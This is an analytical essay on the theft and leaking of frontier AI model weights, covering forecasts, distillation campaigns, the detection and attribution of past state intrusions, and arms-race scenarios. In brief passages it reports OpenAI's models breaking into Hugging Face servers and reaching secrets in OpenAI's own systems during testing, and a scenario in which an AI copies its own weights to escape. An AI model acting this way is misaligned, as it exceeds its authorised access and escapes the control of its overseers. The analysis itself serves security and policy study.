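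Forecasters had little warning of the LLaMA leak. Meta offered an earlier model, OPT-175B, to researchers in May 2022. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a leak or hack by the end of the year. OPT-175B didn't leak in that time, but LLaMA leaked about two months after the question closed.

### Stolen secrets at Google and OpenAI

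Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files to a personal account. By April 2023 he had copied more than 2,000 pages, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, but the charges against him did not involve model weights.

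Ding then founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. According to the indictment, Google discovered the copying only after it learned, in late December 2023, that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. He had started copying about 19 months earlier. The police arrested him in March 2024.

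In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing the rest of the verdict, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

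In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, including his company and a startup investor called MiraclePlus. China Money Network still described him as convicted of economic espionage two months after the judge had ruled otherwise, so anyone counting cases of Chinese state theft from news reports could easily include this one by mistake. Even with a named suspect, his files and an 11-day trial, investigators could not prove that he was working for Beijing.

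The other well-known case took longer to become public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems that hold the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

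OpenAI's silence is a reason to think that any count of thefts may be too low. A company whose weights are stolen may also prefer to tell nobody, and a government that knows about the theft may agree to keep it secret.

### Accidents and intrusions in 2026

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. A default setting on its website system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, which revealed an unreleased model, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. A packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*.

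In April, outsiders were found to have been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release, although Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 companies. They could query the model but did not have its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that they had got in through a supplier. A security executive interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

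Suppliers were a weak point in other cases too. Hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. *AISN 71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, adds that Google linked one of the largest attacks in the same wave to North Korean hackers. So a state-linked group was already attacking the AI industry's software, whether or not it was looking for weights.

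In the most serious incident, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them in July. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the models also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys.

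This resembles Nova's escape in the "Diplomacy" scenario more than a Chinese operation, but Nova copied its own weights, and nobody has confirmed that OpenAI's agents copied theirs. These incidents show that ordinary security at AI companies is uneven. They are weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which developers keep on fewer machines and guard separately.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

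American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of this, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee that April. Also in February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

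Anthropic described a later, bigger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The operators concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

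That comes to 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy customer could easily send. If each answer ran to 500 words, all the text would fill about 86 gigabytes, a small fraction of a multi-terabyte weight file.

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and believe the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

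The advisory lists which American models each company used, but it doesn't show how much any Chinese model gained from them, so the word "core" is hard to check. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But those two came out in August and September 2025, after R1's release in January, so they could have helped only with later versions. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original R1. If they did, R1 is weaker evidence that Chinese companies can manage without American breakthroughs. Just Security makes a similar point about China's apparent efficiency gains, which it attributes only partly to engineering.

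The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. If they are right, the safeguard against distillation that Anthropic built into Fable 5 failed to block much of this data.

China has rejected the general charge. In the spring, the State Department asked its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* then reported an earlier denial by the Chinese Embassy in Washington, which said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models.

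American warnings do not seem to have deterred anyone so far. On 1 May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Washington's plan to stop distillation would frighten Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, the campaign it blamed on Alibaba's operators was then in its second week and continued for another five weeks.

### Why this is not weight theft

In distillation, the copiers send questions to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers, but never take a file from a protected system. News reports still often call this theft, and the OECD entry has "AI Model Theft" in its title. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that distillation today is a common way to make training data. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

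The copier also ends up with much less than a thief would. A company that distils Claude still has to train its own model, which may learn only some of Claude's abilities, while a thief has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Customers can also only query models that the developer offers them. OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so DeepCent could not distil it through public accounts.

The distillation campaigns are good evidence that Chinese companies want what American models can do, and that they will break rules and spend money to get it. The campaigns are weaker evidence that the Chinese state will steal weights. Distillation is cheap and carries little risk of a military response, so there is less need to steal weights while it works. That need could grow if American companies keep their best models to themselves or get better at blocking copiers.

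The campaigns may even be weak evidence against a secret theft so far, because companies that had the weights of Claude or GPT-5 would have less reason to run tens of thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence service might have a stolen model and not share it with those companies.

### What forecasters have been asked

Few people have answered the public forecasting questions on weight theft, and small differences in wording change what the questions measure. The most popular is Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights*, in which traders bet play money. It resolves as yes only if, before 2027, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the thieves took a proprietary model's weights. On 9 May 2026, 36 traders had put the chance at 41%.

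Two automated traders gave much lower estimates, 18% and about 25%. One of them pointed out that a break-in had to succeed, the thieves had to take the weights themselves, and the company had to admit it. None of the four companies had announced such a theft by early December.

Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* is broader, covering any weights from a frontier developer that are "stolen or leaked" before 2030. A leak by a careless customer, as happened with miqu, could count even if no spy was involved. The question had only six forecasters in December 2024, too few for their answers to mean much.

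In September, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident "exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights".

Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, which runs until 2030, is the only one of these questions that names a country. The rules require a very large model, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a public accusation against Russian actors by a government, the victim, a major security firm or a thorough news investigation. Calling the theft "state-sponsored" is not enough. The market's probability was 50% in December 2025, but only three people had traded, and Manifold questions usually start at 50%.

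### A base rate from no known thefts

Another approach is to work from the record. Five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) over the four years from 2023 to 2026 make about 20 company-years, with no publicly known theft of closed weights.

The chance of a theft is above zero even if none has been recorded. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates that chance by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a theft and one without. If *s* thefts have happened in *n* company-years, the chance of one in the next company-year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no thefts in 20 company-years, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

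For five companies, the chance of at least one theft next year is then 1 − (21/22)⁵, or 21%. Accounting for our uncertainty about the true rate, which is the same for every company, gives a more exact figure of 5/26, or 19%.

Much of that figure comes from the imaginary theft. Before any evidence, the rule gives each company a 50% chance of losing its weights in a year, which few people would have believed in 2023. A common alternative adds half a theft and half a quiet year, which lowers the figure to 10%. The record rules out only high rates. If the true chance were 14% per company per year, 20 quiet company-years would still happen about one time in 20, and the chance of at least one theft next year would be over 50%.

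The record is more useful for checking the Manifold price from May. A 41% chance across four companies in the remaining eight months implies about 18% per company per year. At that rate, the chance of no announced thefts in 20 company-years would be under 2%. The traders could have been right only if the risk of theft had risen sharply or companies had become much more willing to disclose thefts.

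### What moves the figure

| What the calculation assumes | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|
| No thefts in 20 company-years | 19% |
| The same, starting with half an imaginary theft | 10% |
| Half of all thefts stay hidden | 33% |
| Three-quarters stay hidden | 51% |
| Only 2026 is relevant | 45% |
| Leaks by people with permission also count | 49% |
| Any theft of secrets or unauthorized access counts | 69% |

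Years without a known theft are weaker evidence if some thefts stay hidden. If only half of all thefts become public, 20 company-years without a known theft are about as informative as 10 would be if every theft became public. The estimated chance of a theft then moves back towards the rule's starting assumption, which on its own would give 83% for five companies. So the 51% in the table mostly reflects how little we know. The chance of a publicly known theft stays at about 19% however many are hidden, because the record counts only public thefts. *AI 2027* needs a theft that the victim notices, but the public doesn't have to hear about it.

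Incentives have changed as well. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China, so it is unsurprising that nobody is known to have stolen them. If we count only 2026 as evidence about 2027, the record shrinks to five company-years and the chance rises to 45%. But a stolen model is hard to sell. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the scale. That leaves mainly thieves who want to use the model themselves. Better security also lowers the odds, although the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that companies still could not keep out a determined leading state.

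A base rate also assumes that the danger is steady, which it isn't in the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, China waits for a model worth stealing because it expects only one chance. Someone in that story who counted thefts in January 2027, a month before the theft, would find none and get the same reassuring answer. If states are holding back on purpose, the quiet years are weak evidence of what they will do once a model can speed up research.

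The last two rows of the table depend on what counts as a similar event. Adding Mistral and counting the LLaMA and miqu leaks gives two events in about 24 company-years. For the original five companies, Ding's theft, the OpenAI forum breach, the unauthorized use of Mythos and the July incident make four events in 20 company-years. But none of the four is known to have involved the theft of a weight file, so the 69% is a reasonable estimate for another embarrassing breach but a poor one for the theft in *AI 2027*.

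The estimate also depends on how the companies are grouped. If we treat each company's four quiet years as separate evidence, the rule gives each company a one-in-six chance, and the chance across all five rises from 19% to 60%, even though the record is the same. The lower figure is easier to defend because the companies face the same attackers and use many of the same suppliers, so one company's experience is evidence about the others.

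The unadjusted record of past thefts implies a 42% chance of at least one theft by the end of 2029, or 59% if half of all thefts stay hidden. Most participants in the November 2024 workshop thought a state would probably steal weights by then. To agree with them, someone starting from the record would have to assume that some thefts are secret or that states now have stronger reasons to try. Both percentages cover theft by anyone from any of five companies. A theft by China from the leading company in early 2027 is a much narrower event, and its date cannot be predicted from a count of past incidents.

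## Detection, attribution and response: the cases against the record of real intrusions

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model, but states have stolen many other secrets. In those cases, victims mostly took months or years to notice the theft, name a culprit and respond, although governments often started repairing their defences quickly. In scenarios where the victim notices a Chinese theft, all three steps usually happen within weeks.

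### What each case assumes

| Case | How soon does the victim notice? | How sure is it of the culprit? | How does the state respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The same morning | Sure of China at once | Officers on OpenBrain's security team, cyberattacks, forces near Taiwan |
| Dean's supplement | Within a month | Sure of China | Helps to improve security over about a year |
| AI Futures Project, theft of Agent-2 | Soon, as the theft is "not subtle" | Silent: the story goes straight to the response | Officers at three companies, stricter contracts |
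| AI Futures Project, theft of Agent-4 | Not in the following month | Nobody knows of a theft | Reacts to China's new lead instead |
| "Arms Race" | Quickly | Sure of China | Covert cyberattacks and vetting, then sanctions a month later |
| "Diplomacy" | When outsiders recognize the AI's writing style | Sure that the AI copied itself | Shutdown, pause in releases, summit |
| *Situational Awareness* | Silent: the essay is about preventing theft | Assumes China | Silent: it proposes security, not reprisals |
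| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Silent: it treats spying as constant | Its defenders think deterrence can work without proof | No set response to a theft |
| Intelligence Rising | Often only near the end; the facilitator decides | The facilitator decides | Attacks, hurried talks or nothing |
| Robot Insurgency | At once, but it is an attack and not a theft | Unsure for a week | Depends on whom the players blame |
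| Red Kraken | Silent: no model theft is played | Silent, for the same reason | Silent: the players are already in a crisis over Taiwan |

Red Kraken is more relevant to weight theft than its moves suggest. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) announced it as a game about China obtaining AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. China's possession of the AI was therefore a premise, and the members of Congress had no theft to discover.

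*AI 2027* and "Arms Race" give the most confident answers on detection, attribution and response, and their authors were in contact with each other. The exercises either don't address these questions or leave the answers to a facilitator.

### Four thefts by states

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's records on its employees, including background checks for security clearances. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012. OPM learned of a breach in March 2014 and watched the intruder for two months before expelling it. During that time the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background checks.

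OPM also missed a second foothold, which an intruder had set up with a contractor's credentials 20 days before the expulsion. Intruders took the background checks from the network in July and August 2014 and personnel records in December. OPM didn't notice suspicious traffic until 15 April 2015. In June and July it announced that the breaches affected 4.2 million personnel records and background checks on more than 20 million people.

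The US government never made a formal public accusation over the OPM breach like those it made in later cases. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015. More than a year later, the Associated Press (2016) still wrote only that the United States "suspects" Chinese espionage. Washington announced no sanctions on China over the breach. The clearest consequences were at OPM, whose director resigned in July 2015 and whose chief information officer left in February 2016.

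SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software many government agencies use to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had broken into the company's network by January 2019. *SolarWinds* (Liang and Kerttunen, 2024) describes how the company unknowingly sent up to 18,000 customers an update containing the spies' code, which the spies then used against about 100 of them. The Justice Department had noticed odd activity by May 2020, but nobody recognized the wider operation until FireEye, a security company, found an intruder in its own network that November. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December.

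Reuters reported a Russian link five days later. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia, while President Trump played down the link. On 5 January 2021 American agencies called the operation "likely" Russian. On 15 April the new administration attributed it to the SVR with "high confidence" and sanctioned six Russian technology companies.

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese group that broke into American telephone and internet companies. The FBI says the campaign began in 2019 and stayed hidden until 2024, according to Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data*. An earlier estimate, recorded by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, put its duration at "at least eight months". An AI developer that similarly underestimated how long an intruder had been in its network could be wrong about which models the intruder had been able to reach.

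The press reported the intrusions in early October 2024. On 25 October the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, publicly blamed people affiliated with China. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company linked to the group on 17 January 2025. But NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (December 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security.

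Of the four cases, Soviet atomic espionage had stakes closest to those of the theft in *AI 2027*. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing British bomb research to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Western governments learned of atomic spies in September 1945, when a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Ottawa. But they did not identify Fuchs until September 1949, after American codebreakers found traces of him in old Soviet cables.

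The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb when British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage in 1953. President Truman decided to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb two days before Fuchs's arrest, mainly in response to the Soviet test, which caused more alarm than the theft that had helped the Soviets build their bomb.

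### How long do intruders stay hidden?

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest figures from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, covering its investigations in 2025. The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery was 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using one especially well-hidden piece of software stayed for nearly 400. The overall median is much lower partly because criminals who lock a victim's files and demand money have to reveal themselves.

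If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would mean that about 16% of spies were discovered within 30 days. The real figure may be lower, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody found. The security forecasters whom Dean polled gave the government a 46.9% chance of learning of a weight theft within 30 days.

But Mandiant measures the time to discovery from the intruder's entry, while in the scenarios it mostly runs from the theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years when they take Agent-2, so by Mandiant's measure they went unnoticed for far longer than most real spies. A fairer comparison is the time from copying the data to discovery.

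OPM had mixed results on that measure. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack* reports that officials found the first breach because they saw large amounts of data leaving at night. They missed the theft of personnel records on 15 December 2014. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) says investigators found signs of that transfer 129 days later in old traffic records. The background checks were stolen at least seven months before anyone noticed.

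### Is a weight file easier to miss?

A frontier model should be harder to steal unnoticed than emails or personnel records, because a large transfer stands out, as the first one at OPM did. Salt Typhoon could hide its transfers more easily because a telephone company's network normally carries other people's data.

This advantage shrinks if the thief works slowly. Three terabytes spread over a year is about 8 gigabytes a day, which is less than a tenth of what the strict upload limit considered earlier would allow and could pass as ordinary traffic.

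A thief who works slowly also ends up with an old model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so pieces taken months apart would come from different versions and might not work together. The faster AI improves, the more a thief has to hurry and risk setting off an alarm. This makes same-day discovery more plausible in *AI 2027* than in a world where a year-old model was still worth having.

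An insider with permission to handle the weights may trigger no alarm, because moving them is part of the job. Mandiant found that North Korean IT workers, who typically take remote jobs under false identities, went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, which suggests how hard insiders are to spot. These workers had to avoid suspicion every day, whereas an insider who helps with a single theft might have to do so only once.

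Even when a company finds an intruder, it may not know what the intruder took. Kutscher warns that many organizations keep activity records for only 90 days, less time than the median espionage intrusion lasts. OPM kept such poor records that investigators said the country would never know for certain everything it had lost, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

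An AI developer could face the same uncertainty. If it found that a spy had access to the servers holding its best model for four months, but its records covered only the last three, it would have to decide whether to tell the government that China might have the weights. The scenarios leave out this possibility, although it may be more likely than either clearly detecting a theft or missing it completely.

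### Governments defend themselves faster than they retaliate

*AI 2027* is most realistic about the first official response. The National Security Council met about SolarWinds four days after FireEye's announcement, and by the end of the month the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies had set up a joint group to handle the breach. The White House could plausibly put its own people on OpenBrain's security team soon after an alarm, but the response might go less smoothly from there. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that agencies were often slow to share information about SolarWinds and that some had not kept enough evidence.

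Attribution can be quick too. The government publicly blamed China for Salt Typhoon within weeks of the first press reports, though it took more than four months after FireEye's announcement to formally name the SVR. Officials are often certain before they accuse anyone publicly, so a President could know within days that China was responsible. But a new kind of theft that depended mainly on an insider might leave fewer of the clues investigators recognize from past operations.

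*AI 2027* departs furthest from the record in its account of retaliation. The President orders cyberattacks in the same month as the theft, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. None of the three computer intrusions led to a publicly known military response, even though the SVR had got into the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, and Salt Typhoon had accessed phone lines used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during an election campaign. The public penalties were sanctions, and there were none for the OPM intrusion.

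Doubt about who carried out an attack is one reason for restraint. Players in a series of cyber-crisis exercises responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues found that players' preferred responses to different suspects were incompatible.

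A government that is sure of the culprit may still put other priorities ahead of a response. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) attributed the pause in Salt Typhoon sanctions to the administration's wish to protect trade with Beijing. The same interests would discourage a response to a theft of weights, unless officials thought the model was worth more than the trade.

In *AI 2027* they probably would, since AI is already the administration's second priority. The stolen records and emails also resembled what American spies collect abroad, which made it harder to treat the intrusions as acts of war. A model that could triple the speed of AI research might seem very different. Covert reprisals might also be missing from the public record. Jake Sullivan promised a response to SolarWinds including tools "seen and unseen".

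The failure of the President's cyberattacks is easier to believe. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. AI may change this, but data centres with no outside connections would be a hard first target.

### Why everyone might keep quiet

A company that loses its best model has reasons to hide the theft, since customers and investors might leave and the government might take over its security. OpenBrain tells the White House anyway, which is plausible because it depends on the administration's goodwill and expects officials to find out. A company with a worse relationship with the administration might tell neither the public nor the FBI, as OpenAI chose to do after its 2023 breach.

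Public bodies also withhold information about intrusions. OPM acknowledged the 2014 theft of documents only after press reports, and did not connect the documents with the background-check systems. According to Liang and Kerttunen, the Justice Department and CISA withheld the fact during the SolarWinds crisis that they had known of suspicious activity months earlier.

Governments may also keep a theft secret to protect the way they learned of it. The decrypted cables that exposed Fuchs also pointed to Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial could have revealed the codebreaking. The public learned of the evidence against him only in the 1990s. If an American agent in Beijing reported that DeepCent had Agent-2, the President might have to choose between accusing China and protecting the agent.

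The thief has even more reason to stay silent. Exposure would invite reprisals and probably end its access. It would also help the victim, which could search its own copy of the model for weaknesses to use against the thief. In July 1945 Truman told Stalin that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little surprise and gave no hint that his spies had been reporting on it for years.

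A thief that keeps a stolen model secret can't use it to deter anyone, and is also limited in what else it can do with the model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, DeepCent prepares a version of Agent-2 for release as Deep-1, but a new name might not hide where the model came from. Users recognized the leaked Mistral model by the way it answered. A thief that used the model only for research inside a closed data centre would be much harder to catch.

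### Four branches from one theft

A theft has different effects on an arms race depending on whether the victim notices it and whether it blames the right state.

**Noticed and attributed.** *AI 2027* follows this branch. In its summary, China succeeds, "but the U.S. government realizes", and so officials become more involved with the leading American company. The theft narrows the gap between the two countries and gives Washington a visible enemy. New security measures and attacks on China's own projects then give China reason to race harder.

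Several things have to happen for a story to reach this point. If the government has a 47% chance of learning of the theft within a month, a 60% chance of then being sure enough of the culprit to act, and a 50% chance of then retaliating in a way China can see, the chance of a prompt, visible confrontation is 14%. The 60% and 50% figures are only for illustration. The events that follow the theft in *AI 2027* would be uncertain even if a theft were guaranteed.

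If the victim notices the theft but cannot attribute it, the victim tightens its security, but the President has no clear target. Officials who already distrust China may blame it, while others suspect Russia, a criminal group or the model itself. Suspicion alone could intensify a race, or uncertainty could delay a response until the thief has the model running. Cooperation also becomes harder, since Washington would hesitate to ask Beijing to help find a copy that Beijing might have stolen.

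**Neither noticed nor attributed.** If nobody notices the theft, OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks without alarming anyone. OpenBrain's leaders may even feel freer to pause for safety work, because they overestimate their lead. China also keeps its access, so it could close more of the gap than it does in *AI 2027*.

The calm lasts only while the thief's capabilities stay hidden. In 1949 American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the Soviet nuclear test, and Washington suddenly had to plan for a nuclear rival years earlier than it had expected. The theft of Agent-4 has a similar effect in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

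**Attributed but not noticed.** A government can blame a rival for a theft it has not detected. If a Chinese company released a model far better than expected, US officials might conclude that it had stolen American weights, even if it had relied on distillation or its own discoveries. China might truthfully deny the theft and not be believed. The accusation could still lead to sanctions and tighter security, so a mistaken belief in a theft could intensify a race as much as a real theft.

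## How much of the predicted arms race depends on the theft

A mistaken accusation of theft could intensify a race only because the two countries already compete and distrust each other. In *AI 2027*, the competition and distrust both exist well before China steals Agent-2. Removing the theft and keeping the rest of the story gives a rough idea of how much the theft contributes to the race.

### The story without the theft

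In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races" by late 2025, one against China and one against its American competitors. In mid-2026 China begins to pool its companies' research, and some Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. All of this happens before any weights are stolen. *AI 2027* says only that the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race".

Without the theft, the President would have no reason to order cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027, and soldiers might join OpenBrain's security team later. Dean expects China to do little to protect its algorithmic secrets until the theft brings it close to OpenBrain, so without the theft American companies could keep learning from Chinese research for longer.

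Removing the theft would change the scenario most in September and October, when OpenBrain's leaders and then the oversight committee hear that DeepCent is two months behind. Without the theft, DeepCent would probably be six or seven months behind, and OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for two or three months and still be ahead.

Without the theft, the United States would have a wider lead, but it still might not pause. In the race ending of AI 2027, the President refuses to pause in November because America is winning, and a wider lead would strengthen that argument. OpenBrain also has American competitors, which in July 2027 release models that approach what it had in January. That puts them about six months behind, as China would be without the theft. But the White House could order American companies to pause together, and it has no such power over DeepCent.

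A wider gap could also make China more dangerous. In August, when DeepCent is two months behind, China's hawks already want action against Taiwan, and a six-month gap would strengthen their case. China's interest in an arms control treaty would probably grow too, because it comes from fear of losing. *Superintelligence Strategy* would predict sabotage at that point, so removing the theft might replace a close race with a crisis over American dominance.

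### Nine months of progress or thirty

Dean's supplement gives an AI R&D progress multiplier for each company:

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |

If DeepCent had used the AI it had in December for the six months from February to August 2027, its multiplier would have stayed at 1.5, and it would have made nine months of ordinary progress on algorithms. With the stolen model, its multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 4 and then to 10. If the climb is smooth, the multiplier averages about 5, and DeepCent makes about 30 months of ordinary progress in the same six months. By this estimate, the theft adds about 21 months of progress.

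The calculation's main assumption is that China's own models would not have improved, which is very unlikely. A fairer comparison would have DeepCent follow OpenBrain's path six months late. DeepCent would then reach a multiplier of about 3 in August, having made about 12 months of progress by then. That is only slightly better than nine months, because OpenBrain was still moving slowly in the second half of 2026.

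The answer changes more if China could close part of the gap by other means:

| China from February to August 2027 | Multiplier in August | Ordinary progress made |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, AI stays as it was in December | 1.5 | 9 months |
| No theft, stays six months behind OpenBrain | 3 | 12 months |
| No theft, narrows the gap to four months | 5 | 20 months |
| Theft, as in the story | 10 | 30 months |

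If spies' reports and pooled chips could have brought DeepCent within four months of OpenBrain, the stolen weights account for about 10 months of progress instead of 21.

OpenBrain makes about 57 months of ordinary progress in the same half-year, so China falls further behind in ability even with the theft. If DeepCent had stayed at 1.5 times the ordinary rate of progress, it would have been about seven calendar months behind in August, barely worse than where it started, because OpenBrain makes most of its progress in the last few weeks.

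These figures also leave out the jump in ability on the day of the theft, which understates the theft's value. They overstate it by including all of DeepCent's speedup after February, even the part that comes from algorithmic secrets. A month of ordinary research at DeepCent is probably worth less than one at OpenBrain, which has more chips for experiments. The multipliers are Dean's guesses about AI that did not yet exist.

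### Would the race be close anyway?

Many readers of *AI 2027* thought the scenario underestimated China. They expected China's researchers, power supply and companies to keep it competitive whether or not it stole the weights. On this view, the close race has several causes, each enough to produce it.

*Why America Wins*, a reply by the scenario's team at the AI Futures Project, argued that chips matter most. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. It also doubted that talent could make up the difference. In its model, AI that expands the pool of top researchers a thousandfold speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. It therefore thought that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent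 would have little effect.

This may be too dismissive. If research speed rises smoothly with the size of the talent pool, two to four times the talent would still make research 40–90% faster, which is close to the speedup Agent-1 gives OpenBrain.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project also gives two reasons why China, with a fifth of America's chips, would be only three to six months behind through 2028. (In the story itself, China is two months behind in August 2027.) Neither reason is the theft of weights. First, China pools its chips, so its single project has 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. Second, algorithmic secrets leak constantly through hiring, published papers, conversations with the models and spying, which keeps all the big companies in both countries within a year or so of each other.

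China has not visibly pooled its chips, and no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model. Yet the real gap is about the size of the one in *AI 2027* before the theft. The AI Futures Project put it at about seven months in August 2026. Other measures give a confusing picture:

- Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
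- In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the difference at around 3%.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

A small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. If American companies needed nine months to gain the last 3%, the gap could correctly be described as either 3% or nine months. The outlook also changed in November. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) describes how Washington and the American companies acted that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once.

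Those three routes show how much of China's position may depend on America even without stolen weights. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divided Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models for research. They wanted to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The more Chinese companies rely on copying, the more an American pause would slow them too. OpenBrain's committee never considers this when it treats DeepCent's two-month lag as the time it has left.

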